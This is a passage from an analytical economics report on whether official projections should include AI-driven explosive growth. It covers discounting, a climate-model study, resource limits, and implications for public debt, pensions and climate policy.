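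The Ramsey rule complicates the odds, because the fast-growth side wins only if people are richer and an extra dollar matters less to them. If incomes had doubled by the time MacAskill won, and η is 1, each dollar of his winnings would be worth half as much to him as a dollar today. His break-even probability would then be 33 percent instead of 20. The same adjustment applies to Moll, who would lose only when a dollar mattered less to him, so he could rationally take the bet if he put the chance of fast growth anywhere below a third.

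An earlier pair of bets, which the economist Bryan Caplan describes in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, partly avoids this problem by paying in index-fund shares, which would probably gain value in a boom. In one of them, Matthew Barnett wins $4,000 worth of shares at 2023 prices if world output or world energy use grows by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043, and otherwise loses $1,000 worth. He breaks even if his chance of winning is 20 percent, and because energy use alone could win him the bet, the chance of explosive growth can be somewhat lower than that.

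## A climate-economy model with AI growth added

The growth forecasts by Christensen, Müller, Rennert and their colleagues help set the path of productivity in DICE, the most widely used integrated assessment model. The United States and other governments have used DICE to estimate the social cost of carbon. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* and calculated how faster growth would affect emissions, temperature and the social cost of carbon.

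### How DICE works

William Nordhaus developed the first version around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024) describes the current one, which treats the world as a single economy with one product. Capital, labor and TFP determine output, and both population and TFP follow paths fixed in advance. Output causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys a share of output that rises with the square of the temperature increase. That share is 3.1 percent at 3°C and 7 percent at 4.5°C. Cutting emissions also costs money. Eliminating them would have cost 11 percent of output in 2020 and would cost 2.7 percent in 2100. A computer searches for the rates of saving and emission cuts that give the highest total welfare over the coming centuries, as if a single planner ran the world.

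### Two ways for AI to raise growth

Ye and colleagues add a sector that produces AI, using its own capital and 0.3 percent of the world's workers. AI raises TFP growth according to

TFP growth = DICE's rate + θ × extra AI output × A^(−β),

where A is the level of TFP, θ sets the size of the effect, and β has the same role as in the earlier models of automated research. AI also automates tasks, which raises capital's share of income from 30 percent towards a ceiling. A higher capital share weakens diminishing returns, so each round of investment adds more output.

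In this model, unlike in the SSPs, higher output therefore speeds up technical progress. But the effect is weak even in the faster of the two cases, where β is 2 and capital's share can reach 40 percent. In that case, doubling TFP eventually makes output about 3.2 times as large. If AI capital grows in proportion, AI output rises by only about half, because the AI workforce stays the same. Each unit of AI output then contributes a quarter as much as before, so AI's total contribution to growth falls by more than 60 percent. AI also doesn't speed up the AI sector's own technology, which improves at a rate fixed in advance.

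In the slower case, AI resembles earlier information technology. It raises TFP by 0.265 percent by 2030, half of Acemoglu's central estimate, and capital's share can't exceed 34 percent. That TFP gain already looks too low, because the formula of Korinek and colleagues gives a gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026.

The faster case treats AI as another industrial revolution. Ye and colleagues estimate that the first three industrial revolutions multiplied growth by 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1. They chose parameters that multiply DICE's per-person growth rate for 2100 by about 2.3, from 1.8 to 4.1 percent.

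That is a modest reading of history. In Hanson's series, the industrial era made world growth more than 140 times faster, because he compared the whole farming era with the rate that industrial growth was approaching. Ye and colleagues compared shorter periods. For the first industrial revolution, they used English productivity growth, which rose from 2 to 5 percent per decade. Growth "like an industrial revolution" can therefore mean 4 percent a year or far more than 30 percent.

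### What happens to the climate

The table compares the two AI cases with DICE. Under weak policy, the world carbon price is $6 a ton in 2020 and rises 2.5 percent a year. Under best policy, the carbon price is the one that maximizes welfare in the model.

| | DICE without AI | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person in 2100, before climate damage | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
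| World output in 2100 as a multiple of 2020 | 6 | 7 | 25 |
| **Weak policy** | | | |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tons of CO2 | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Social cost of carbon per ton, 2025 | $84 | $61 | $105 |
| Social cost of carbon per ton, 2100 | $492 | $376 | $4,239 |
| **Best policy** | | | |
| Carbon price per ton, 2025 | $69 | $53 | $36 |
| Carbon price per ton, 2050 | $132 | $105 | $105 |
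| Carbon price per ton, 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |
| Warming by 2100 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |

(The output multiples are estimates based on the paper's figures for spending on emission cuts. They assume a policy that keeps warming below 2°C.)

Ye and colleagues call the faster case "explosive", but its growth rate is only about a seventh of the 30 percent threshold, and income takes 17 years to double. That growth rate is at the low end of the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest for the United States.

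The model assigns emissions to each dollar of capital, with a higher rate for AI capital because data centers use so much electricity. It has no separate energy sector, so it gives no figures for energy use. In the faster case, AI computing and its equipment add 40 billion tons to emissions in 2100, and the larger economy adds 21 billion. Carbon savings from AI lower the total by about a tenth, but they would have to reach 90 percent to cancel the increase.

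In the slower case, the larger economy adds 13 billion tons and computing adds 10 billion, so studies that count only data centers would miss over half of the increase. In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) also object that research has concentrated on AI's own footprint, and they include AI's effect on economic growth in their framework.

The cost of carbon in the slower case is below DICE's only because Ye and colleagues assume that AI helps people adapt to warming, for example through better flood forecasts. In their model, AI can eventually prevent up to 42 percent of climate damage, and it reaches half of that potential by 2050. Without this assumption, the cost in 2025 is $83, almost the same as in DICE. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet shows how much damage AI can prevent.

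The $4,239 figure is even less reliable because it includes damage after 2100, when warming under weak policy peaks at 6.9°C. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their damage formula to estimates for warming of up to 4°C and warn against using it beyond that. At 6.9°C the formula gives a loss of about 17 percent of output, which may be far too low.

### More to lose, and more to spend

Under the best policy, the carbon price in the faster case is about half the DICE price in 2025 but more than 50% above it by 2100. Fast growth raises the price in later decades because climate damage in DICE is proportional to output, so if the world is four times as rich, the same warming costs four times as much.

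A richer world can also pay for more protection. In 2100, the planner in the faster case spends $95 trillion a year, less than 3 percent of output, to eliminate emissions. Without AI, the planner spends $11 trillion and cuts them by 77 percent.

By then, eliminating the last ton of emissions costs about $490 in the model, while emitting a ton under weak policy in the faster case does $4,239 of damage. Countries might still fail to act, since each would pay for its own cuts while most of the benefit went to others. But so large a gap mainly reflects the assumption that policy stays weak even as the world becomes about 25 times richer.

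Policy also determines how much of AI's benefit is left after warming. Ye and colleagues estimate that AI in the faster case is worth a permanent 87 percent increase in consumption. Extra warming cancels about a quarter of this gain under weak policy and 1 percent under the best policy. In the slower case, the gain is only 7.6 percent, and warming cancels about a fifth of it under weak policy and 4 percent under the best policy. The losses are larger if warming slows economic growth instead of destroying a share of each year's output. Under weak policy, the climate costs of the slower case then slightly exceed its benefits.

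Ye and colleagues conclude that climate policy encourages investment in AI. In their faster case, the planner invests 12.7 percent of output in AI in 2100 if policy limits warming to 2°C, but 5.1 percent under weak policy. That conclusion depends on the planner counting climate damage to the whole world when deciding how much AI capital to build. A company that builds a data center bears almost none of that damage, so it has little reason to limit its investment. Under weak policy, private investment and emissions could therefore both be higher than in the model.

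### What a dollar of damage in 2100 is worth today

The carbon price in 2025 is low because of discounting. The people who pay for emission cuts today are poorer than the people who will benefit, and faster economic growth widens that gap. The Ramsey rule, which the previous section used for interest rates, sets the discount rate equal to impatience plus η times per-person growth.

Suppose impatience is 0.5 percent a year and η is 1.5. With growth of 2 percent, the discount rate is 0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5 percent. A dollar of damage in 2100, 74 years from now, is then worth e^(−0.035 × 74), or about 7.5 cents today. With growth of 10 percent, the discount rate is 15.5 percent, and the same dollar is worth about a thousandth of a cent.

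A richer world has more to lose from climate change. Consider damage that takes a fixed share of income and would cost $1 at today's income. By 2100 it would cost $4.39 if income grows 2 percent a year and $1,636 if it grows 10 percent. Discounted to today, those losses are worth 33 cents and 1.7 cents, so faster growth lowers the value of preventing the damage by a factor of 19. If the damage stayed at $1 however much income grew, the factor would be 7,000, and climate change in a fast-growing world would seem almost irrelevant.

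For damage proportional to income, the effective discount rate is

impatience + (η − 1) × growth.

If η is 1, growth doesn't change the weight of future damage, because people lose more dollars but each dollar matters proportionally less. Ye and colleagues set η at 1.35, so faster growth reduces that weight only moderately. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), an earlier draft of the DICE paper, uses the value of 1.5, with impatience of 1 percent.

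Even at ordinary growth rates, the estimated cost of carbon depends heavily on the discount rate. In DICE, the cost in 2020 is $176 a ton at a constant discount rate of 2 percent and $32 at 5 percent. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses a different model and gets a similar figure, $185, at a near-term rate of 2 percent. Much of the disagreement between published estimates therefore comes from discounting.

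One reason not to apply the 10 percent calculation directly to policy is that nobody knows whether such growth will happen. If it has a 20 percent chance and growth is otherwise 2 percent, a dollar of damage in 2100 is worth about 6 cents today. That is only a fifth less than if 2 percent growth were certain, because nearly all of the value comes from the slow-growth future.

The other is that the rule depends on income growth among the people who suffer the damage. DICE has a single average consumer, and Ye and colleagues leave out the distribution of income. If AI makes the owners of capital rich while a farmer's income stays the same until 2100, the discount rate for the farmer's losses is just the 0.5 percent for impatience. A dollar of damage to the farmer in 2100 is then worth 69 cents today, however fast the world economy grows.

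### Resource use in a much larger economy

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, consider much faster growth. They argue that AI systems developed in a growth-focused economy will promote growth at the expense of people and the environment. To show how widely expectations differ, they turned published accounts of AI's future into paths for world income per person.

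The last column below shows how much resource use per dollar of output would have to fall each year on those paths to keep each person's resource use at its 2025 level.

| Scenario | Growth per person | Income in 2050 as a multiple of 2025 | Required yearly fall in resources per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 2.1% | 1.7 | 2% |
| Modest growth (from Acemoglu) | 2.2% | 1.7 | 2% |
| Widespread adoption (from Goldman Sachs) | 2.7% for ten years, then 2.1% | 1.8 | 2% |
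| Full automation over 20 years (from Korinek and Suh) | Rises to 18% by 2045 | 15 | 10% |
| Intelligence explosion (from Aschenbrenner) | 15% in 2027, then 30% | 490 | 22% |

(In a further scenario, based on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI causes human extinction and output falls to zero in 2031.)

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because its scale would probably overwhelm any gains in efficiency. They base this on studies of past growth and on the rebound effect, in which more efficient production leads people to consume more, rather than on a model of resource use.

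On energy, arithmetic supports them if efficiency keeps improving at its usual pace. Ye and colleagues cite a worldwide improvement of about 1.75 percent a year since 2010. If that continued, energy use per person in 2050 would be about 10 times today's level in the full-automation scenario and more than 300 times in the intelligence explosion. Technology that advances fast enough to produce such growth should also improve efficiency faster. Data centers have cut the energy needed per unit of computation by around 20 percent a year, though no whole economy has come close to that rate.

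The claim that resource use leads to catastrophe is weaker, at least for carbon. In Ye and colleagues' faster case, limiting warming to 2°C reduces AI's benefits by only 3 percent, even though output rises about 25-fold by 2100. O'Neill and colleagues recommend capping total energy and material use, which would prevent a rebound. The 2°C limit works similarly and doesn't require anyone to give up growth as a goal. However, DICE assumes that every country cooperates, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. It also includes nothing that could replace lost species or farmland the way clean energy can replace fossil fuels.

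Clean energy also has a limit, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after 333 years if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, and after 67 years at 15 percent. The higher rate is how fast electricity use by AI has grown recently, but AI accounted for only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use in 2024. Applying that rate to all energy use from the start makes the limit look closer than it is. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper presents solar power stations in space as the obvious next step.

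Serious warming would come long before boiling, though. With the climate sensitivity in DICE, waste heat from about 100 times today's energy use would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, even without carbon emissions. Energy use growing by 15 percent a year would reach that level in a little over 30 years. In the intelligence explosion, with efficiency improving at its usual pace, energy use would reach it in the mid-2040s. Fusion power wouldn't avoid the problem, but solar panels on the ground largely would, because most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the Earth anyway.

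## Why official projections leave explosive growth out

Of the projections and models described so far, only some of those built to study AI include growth above 10 percent a year.

| Projection or model | Runs to | Fastest growth per year | Growth of technology | How AI enters | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate pathways (SSPs) | 2100 | 3.0% per person (world average, SSP5) | Assumed | It doesn't | No |
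| OECD long-run scenarios | 2100 | 2.9% (world, today) | Assumed | It doesn't | No |
| CBO baseline | 2056 | 2.1% (US capacity, to 2030) | Assumed | 0.1 points of TFP growth a year in the first decade | For the first decade only |
| Budget scenarios by Dynan and coauthors | 2056 | 2.7% (US) | Assumed | Up to 1 extra point of TFP growth a year | No |
| Rennert and colleagues | 2300 | 4.4% per person (rich countries, 99th percentile) | Past data and expert judgment | Not separately | Yes |
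| Ye and colleagues | 2100 and beyond | 4.1% per person (world) | Partly generated | An AI sector raises TFP and automates tasks | No |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | 15.4% (US) | Assumed, apart from a small research effect | AI does a growing share of office work | No |
| Network model by Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years | No limit | Generated | AI does research | No |

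Even someone who takes explosive growth seriously can reasonably leave it out of a baseline. A baseline is a single path, and CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose the US economy has a 20 percent chance of growing by 15 percent a year for 30 years, and otherwise grows by 1.7 percent a year. The median outcome is an economy 1.7 times as large as today's. The average is an economy nearly 15 times as large, which matches neither possible outcome. The slow path is therefore a sensible baseline. But alternative scenarios are meant to show what could happen if the baseline is wrong, so this argument doesn't justify leaving explosive growth out of all of them.

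### The growth rate is a choice

The OECD's modelers choose the growth rate of the technological frontier themselves, so their models produce explosive growth only if someone enters a high enough rate. That doesn't justify leaving explosive growth out, since the OECD lowered the rate by half a point and could also raise it.

Raising the frontier growth rate a lot would cause a technical problem, though. The convergence rule behind the climate pathways assumes that each country's productivity grows at the frontier's rate plus whatever the country gains by catching up. This assumption hardly matters when the frontier rate is 1 percent, but at 30 percent, productivity in Chad would grow by at least 30 percent a year as soon as American companies automated their research, whether or not Chad had the electricity and chips to run AI.

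*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop instead expected advanced economies to gain most, because they have better infrastructure, more skilled workers and easier access to finance. A modeler who wanted a fast scenario would therefore have to add a delay before new technology crosses borders. That takes some guesswork, but so does deciding how quickly poor countries will catch up over the next 75 years.

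### Parameters from decades of steady growth

The OECD bases its 1 percent figure on the past three decades, and Rennert and colleagues trimmed their fastest growth projections partly because nothing comparable happened in the past century. Relying on past growth works well as long as the structure of the economy stays the same.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains why it might not, using a different formula for output in each of three eras. In all three formulas, A is technology and F is a function that turns inputs into output.

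- Before the Industrial Revolution, output was A × F(T, L). Land (T) was scarce, technology hardly improved, and the number of workers (L) grew until people lived near subsistence.
- In the industrial era, output is A × F(K, L). Companies can build as much capital (K) as they like, but workers are now scarce.
- Once AI and robots can do any human work, output is A × F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that replace workers. Companies can build more of these too, so no scarce input is left to slow growth.

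An economist in 1700 with excellent data on land and labor would have projected stagnation, but workers' earnings in the advanced countries have since grown about 20-fold. Official models today use some version of the second formula, with parameters based on data from a period when M was close to zero. Economists can learn very little from such data about an economy in which M is large.

However, Korinek's third formula assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so it excludes the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti consider severe. A modeler who rejects that assumption has a real argument for slower growth, but the argument depends on how well machines can replace workers, and historical averages don't settle that question either.

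The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has shown that ordinary parameters don't prevent a model from exploding. In a simulation to 2060 for BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), its economists set productivity growth, profit margins and the turnover of products at standard values. They also matched labor's share of income and the interest rate before AI to data and established estimates. Then they varied how many tasks AI can automate and how much innovation depends on consumer demand, which gave four futures:

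- Business as usual, with growth of 2 percent a year.
- A bounded boost, which raises growth permanently by a fixed amount. BIS notes that this hasn't happened since the Industrial Revolution.
- Transformative AI, in which AI sustains its own improvement, growth keeps rising and labor's share of income falls towards zero.
- A demand bottleneck, in which growth first rises and later drops below 2 percent.

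The last case resembles Martin Ford's argument that workers are also customers. In it, companies expect to have too few customers, so they don't invest in automating the next task. BIS classifies the third case as explosive growth, though the scale on its growth chart is marked only up to 5 percent a year, a sixth of the threshold used in this report.

Decades of steady growth are a good source for the numbers in a baseline. Official models leave out explosive growth because modelers decided, before choosing those numbers, not to include machines that can replace workers.

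### Current law and Congress

CBO has to project the budget under current law, and its numbers are useful only if both parties accept them. Current law sets tax rates and pension formulas but not the rate of technical progress, so the agency can assume any rate it can defend.

A very high growth rate would be hard to defend, and CBO has a good reason to be cautious about putting one in its baseline. If the baseline assumed 15 percent growth, Congress could cut taxes and still point to falling projected debt, and the country would be left with more debt if the boom never came. Leaving out a boom that does come would probably be the less expensive mistake, at least if the government can tax the new income. CBO's alternative scenarios carry much less of this risk because Congress doesn't measure the cost of new laws against them.

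British officials have kept a similar rule and still considered an extreme scenario. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures and assumes in each that the British government adopts no new policies in response. In the most extreme, called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive work from 2029. A no-new-policy rule also can't be the main reason that projections in general leave out explosive growth, because climate modelers leave it out too, and they don't write for a legislature.

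### Scenarios that vary something else

The climate pathways and the OECD's six scenarios were made for studying questions about climate change. The OECD holds technical progress the same across its six scenarios, which is good practice because readers otherwise couldn't tell which assumption caused a difference in the results.

The argument for leaving out explosive growth is weaker when growth strongly affects what the scenarios are meant to study. In the model by Ye and colleagues, AI raised emissions in 2100 by up to 79 percent under weak policy. Scenario designers who want to cover futures where cutting emissions is easy and futures where it is hard should consider a cause that large.

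Even in their optimistic cases for AI, the IMF and the World Bank allow for considerably faster growth, but nothing close to double digits. In January 2026 the IMF published an optimistic case in which AI adds 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term (Financial News, 2026). Added to the 3.3 percent the IMF expected for that year, this makes at most 4.1 percent. Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory* reports that, under the World Bank's optimistic assumptions, world growth in the 2030s could exceed its average in the 2000s. The World Bank estimates that the world economy could sustainably grow by 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s and can grow by about 2.2 percent a year this decade.

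One cause may be the research available to official forecasters. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that most academic forecasts assume AI won't get any better. He names Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, which both extrapolate from what existing systems can do. BIS collects these two estimates and others, and finds that most put AI's contribution to productivity growth below one percentage point a year. An official body that takes its optimistic case from the top of this range also adopts the assumption that AI won't improve.

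That assumption has held up poorly. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. In March 2024 these were tasks that take people about 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they were tasks that take people 12 hours, a 180-fold increase. The measurements cover only software tasks, at modest reliability, but a scenario described as optimistic should allow for some progress of this kind.

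### Models that break down

Some models of fast growth, including Roodman's curve and the network model by Davidson and colleagues, give unusable results because output becomes infinite at a finite date. Formulas fitted to ordinary conditions, such as those behind the budget estimates, fail much earlier.

This is a good reason not to publish a projection that ends in a singularity, but most of the disputed growth is finite. Modelers also have several ways to keep their results finite. Korinek and colleagues end their projections in 2030, before robots have much effect. Ye and colleagues cap capital's share of income. In other models, scarce land and energy keep growth fast but steady.

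Cunningham knows of only two concrete economic forecasts that allow for AI able to do all human work, and neither projects infinite output. In Korinek and Suh's forecast, GDP triples over 15 years, or 7.6 percent growth a year. In Epoch AI's GATE model, world output has grown tenfold by the time full automation arrives in 2034, which would take growth of about 29 percent a year starting from 2025. In both forecasts, wages rise at first, then collapse around the time machines can do all human work or some time after.

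A related but stronger objection is that real GDP compares what people buy in different years, and this comparison means less as the products change. After a thousandfold increase, an economist could hardly say what the number measures. But a modeler can stop the projection at a tenfold increase, or also report energy use and the supply of particular goods, which most climate studies need anyway.

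### Too unlikely, or impossible to date

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of US output per person from 1870 to 2024, extended to 2050 along several paths. One path, labeled a benign singularity, shoots upward because machines learn to produce everything, while another falls to zero because machines wipe out humanity. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, say there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either.

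They prefer a path on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. That is the low end of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. After ten years, it would make people about 3 percent richer than they would otherwise be, compared with 16 percent at the median and 34 percent at the high end. Their chart therefore shows a barely visible improvement and a path to infinity, but no line for growth of 5 or 10 percent a year, which is what economists actually disagree about.

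Others, such as Liu and McKibbin, stress uncertainty rather than arguing that explosive growth is unlikely. Barhoumi and colleagues go further, writing that policymakers can't confidently assume any single "baseline" AI future.

The best reason to leave explosive growth out of a baseline projection is that it is unlikely. The survey by Karger and colleagues implies a 1.4 percent chance of double-digit growth, and even if the chance were ten times that, the median of the distribution would hardly change.

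The argument is much weaker for alternative scenarios, partly because the projections run for so long. If explosive growth had a 1 percent chance of beginning in any given year, it would have a 10 percent chance of beginning within CBO's ten-year window, 26 percent within 30 years and just over 50 percent by 2100. An economist who thinks explosive growth is very unlikely to begin in the next few years, and has no idea when it might begin after that, can't conclude that it is very unlikely this century.

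Modelers can also handle unknown timing in the usual way, by running the same scenario with an early and a late start. Climate researchers already use assumptions that critics call extreme, such as SSP3's population of almost 13 billion.

### Fear of looking credulous

Economists rarely write down that they are afraid of looking foolish, so the evidence that this fear keeps explosive growth out of projections is mostly indirect. In notes from a 2025 conference where the economic effects of AI were a recurring subject, Cunningham observes that many people publish dates for when AI will reach some level of ability, but very few publish what would then happen to GDP, wages or the price of land. He compares this to early 2020, when governments had to decide on lockdowns and needed a clear idea of what would happen without them. He suggests paying a couple of dozen graduate students to write short,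 explicit forecasts and giving prizes for the most compelling. That would at least change the current incentives, which discourage people from publishing such forecasts.

Economists who do publish explosive scenarios risk ridicule, as the Dallas chart shows. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, called its two extreme lines "fan fiction" and a sign that hype about AI had gone too far. One blogger's mockery does little harm, and Wynne and Derr had called the lines hypothetical and played them down in the text. But Richey fairly pointed out that no model, regression or even spreadsheet lay behind them.

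Disclaimers are another sign of caution. Wynne and Derr state that their views are not those of the Federal Reserve. The survey by Karger and colleagues, which the Chicago Fed issued as a working paper, and the IMF note by Barhoumi and colleagues carry similar notices. The British scenarios open with the words "This is not a statement of policy". Such notices are standard for staff research, so they don't prove embarrassment, but they let an institution publish work on extreme growth without endorsing its numbers.

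Fear of ridicule has no merit as a reason to leave explosive growth out, because it has nothing to do with whether growth will explode. Protecting an institution's credibility is a more respectable reason, since a budget office that loses readers' trust over one chart will also lose its influence over ordinary tax bills. The office can address that risk as BIS did, by deriving the extreme case from a published model and showing it next to less extreme ones.

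The risk to reputations may also be shrinking. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that hundreds of economists publicly acknowledged in July 2026 how little they can tell about AI's effects. An economist who now says the same is unlikely to look eccentric, though admitting ignorance is still much easier than publishing a projection that includes 15 percent growth.

### How far official bodies have gone

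By late 2026, several official bodies had considered AI that would transform the economy, but they were vague about growth. The clearest example is Take-Off, a scenario from Britain's Government Office for Science in which AI compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years and companies adopt it quickly. Yet by 2030 growth has only reached the levels of the post-war boom, about 3 percent a year in Britain. For the following decade, the office writes that growth "could reach unprecedented levels", without giving a figure. Korinek and colleagues get 15 percent from less capable AI, though their figure depends on enormous investment.

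In a less extreme but gloomier British scenario, AI can do most remote work from 2029. However, unemployment cuts consumer spending and much of the profit goes to foreign companies, which together cancel almost all the growth Britain would otherwise have gained. Like BIS, the Government Office for Science treats weak consumer demand as a serious possibility. Projections for a single country must also account for profits that go abroad, which a model of the world economy can ignore. The office leaves open how likely each of its five scenarios is and intends them for testing policies.

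The IMF exercise took place in December 2025 with around 50 participants. To avoid arguing about whether the technology was possible, they assumed that by the early 2030s AI could do a wide range of mental and physical work. They compared slow, uneven adoption with "runaway diffusion", looking five years ahead. Growth is higher in the runaway case, but Barhoumi and colleagues do not quantify the difference. They also summarize research in which physical work limits output even when intelligence becomes abundant, making explosive growth unlikely without a major structural change.

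Central banks have a special interest in the subject because they need an estimate of the natural interest rate, the rate that keeps the economy in balance. Bank of England's *Transformative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the program of a two-day workshop in June, lists Sarah Breeden, one of the Bank's deputy governors, as the opening speaker. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank the same month, gave a formula for the natural rate in an economy whose machines can build more machines:

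natural interest rate = output per unit of machines − depreciation rate.

For the machines in the earlier example of 30 percent growth, the formula gives an interest rate of 84 percent after inflation, a level no central bank has experience with. Before such an economy arrives, Korinek sees investment in AI pushing the rate up and workers who fear for their jobs pushing it down by saving more. In the BIS simulation, the rate also rises with transformative AI, but it eventually falls below its starting level if demand runs short.

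Korinek also listed the signs that might accompany a take-off. Money, chips, talent and energy flow into AI, and AI improves rapidly. Other sciences then speed up, mental work loses value, and robots that build robots reduce the value of physical work. Rapid economic growth comes last. If he is right about the order, modelers who wait for growth statistics before writing a rapid-growth scenario will finish it too late to be useful.

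Korinek spoke for himself, not for the Bank or for Anthropic, where he also works. Neither his slides nor any of the official exercises gives a growth path of 10 percent a year or more that a pension analyst or climate modeler could enter into a spreadsheet. Anyone who needs one still has to get it from academic papers, Epoch AI or a company that sells AI.

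## What the omission means for planning

Governments can't know which growth path they are on, but they can look for plans that work on more than one. Suppose an economy has a 95 percent chance of growing by 2 percent a year until 2100 and a 5 percent chance of growing by 10 percent. In the slow case it ends up 4.3 times as large as in 2026, and in the fast case about 1,150 times. The median outcome is 4.3. The mean is

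0.95 × 4.3 + 0.05 × 1,150 = about 62.

A planner shouldn't follow either number blindly. The median would still be 4.3 if the chance of fast growth were 49 percent. The mean depends almost entirely on the assumed fast growth rate, and would be more than 13 million if that rate were 30 percent instead of 10.

The mean also gives a dollar the same weight in the fast future as in the slow one, though people 1,150 times richer would hardly notice it. If someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much (η = 1 in the Ramsey rule), the gamble is worth as much as a certain 5.7-fold rise in income. If η is 1.5, it is worth a 4.8-fold rise. Both are much closer to the median than to the mean.

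This calculation assumes that everyone shares in the boom. A worker whose income stayed flat until 2100 in the fast future would be poorer than in the slow one. With η at 1, a dollar of help would be worth 4.3 times as much to that worker as in the slow future, so help could matter most in the fast one.

Compensating the losers can take a smaller share of the gains when growth is faster, though. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, keeping office workers' income at its no-AI level would take a little over a third of the extra GDP. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case with slower growth, in which AI spreads as it does in the substantial scenario but mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them and runs into a shortage of capital. In that case, GDP in 2030 is only 7.2 percent higher than without AI, labor income falls, and compensating the office workers would take 84 percent of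 the gain.

For any decision, a planner can ask whether a modest chance of very fast growth would change the choice, whether it would be worse to plan for such growth and not get it or to be unprepared for it, and whether a later government could reverse the decision.

### Public debt

The usual argument for planning on slow growth is that it is cautious, since a boom would pay for itself. Jack Clark of Anthropic has made part of this argument, saying that the tax windfall from extreme growth could let policymakers help displaced workers on a scale "unimaginable today" (Fortune, 2026).

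The argument is mostly right for debt. With the starting debt, primary deficit and 2 percent interest rate from the earlier example, debt is 161 percent of GDP after 30 years of 2 percent growth. After 30 years of 10 percent growth, it is 35 percent of GDP if interest rates stay at 2 percent, and 161 percent if they rise to 10 percent. A 5 percent chance of the boom therefore lowers expected debt by at most 6 percentage points. Expected debt, unlike expected output, doesn't depend mainly on the fast-growth case, so a possible boom is a poor reason to borrow more today.

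In Khabarhub's *Will AI Pay Off the West's Debts?* (2025), Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the IMF, considers whether rich countries could safely borrow against "ultra-rich future generations" and warns against staking everything on it. AI would shift income to capital, which is harder to tax than labor because its owners are politically powerful and can move it abroad. In Arab News' *Will AI solve wealthy countries' debt woes?*, Rogoff adds that politicians might spend any extra revenue. Rich countries could already have managed their finances better but, despite their wealth, did not.

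Baker (2026) argues in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* that nobody needs to worry about US debt if AI is about to transform the economy, or if it is a bubble about to collapse. He thinks everyone in the debate expects one of these two outcomes. But AI could also be a valuable technology that adds half a percentage point to growth, which would still leave the debt at 136 percent of GDP in 2056.

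Even governments that are optimistic about AI need a fallback. According to The Daily Economy's *AI Won't Fix America's Looming Debt Crisis*, Vanguard's chief economist, Joe Davis, sees up to a 50 percent chance that AI will prevent a debt-driven malaise, which leaves at least an even chance that it won't.

If a government borrows too much and no boom comes, taxpayers bear the cost for decades. Borrowing too little before a boom means that people in the 2020s go without for the benefit of far richer successors. Dynan and colleagues find no clear guidance in theory on how to avoid that loss. An ideal planner who expected a boom might let people consume more now, or have them save more to take advantage of higher returns.

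A modest chance of fast growth affects how a government should borrow. If growth and interest rates both jumped to 10 percent, existing debt of 101 percent of GDP would fall to about 47 percent over ten years if its interest rate were fixed at 2 percent, but would stay at 101 percent if its rate rose with the market. Long-term bonds therefore protect taxpayers against a boom that raises interest rates, though investors usually charge more to lend for longer.

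### Pension promises

A boom wouldn't necessarily rescue public pensions. As the Cato Institute (2026) points out, faster productivity growth quickly raises Social Security benefits for new retirees, and longer lives would add to the cost. If wages stay flat, benefits won't rise this way, but neither will payroll tax revenue.

Fast growth could change whether it is better to raise or lower the retirement age. The United States has raised the age for full benefits from 65 to 67, and an aging population is a reason to raise it further. But if AI leaves the economy permanently short of jobs, Dynan and colleagues suggest that policymakers might lower it to free up work for others. Opening jobs for younger workers was also one of the motives for creating Social Security in the 1930s.

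Both mistakes are hard to correct. Someone who loses benefits at 80 may not live to see the boom that made the cut unnecessary, and a government that promises too much has to take money from people too old to earn it back. With a 5 percent chance of fast growth, it makes sense to keep planning for an aging society. But Congress could announce increases in the retirement age decades in advance, as it has done before, and cancel them before they take effect if work becomes scarce.

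### Emission cuts

In the example, the possibility of explosive growth barely changes climate policy. With the discounting assumptions used earlier, preventing damage in 2100 is worth about 5 percent less than if slow growth were certain, whether or not the damage grows with income. The reduction may be even smaller, because a larger economy could emit more and warm the planet further.

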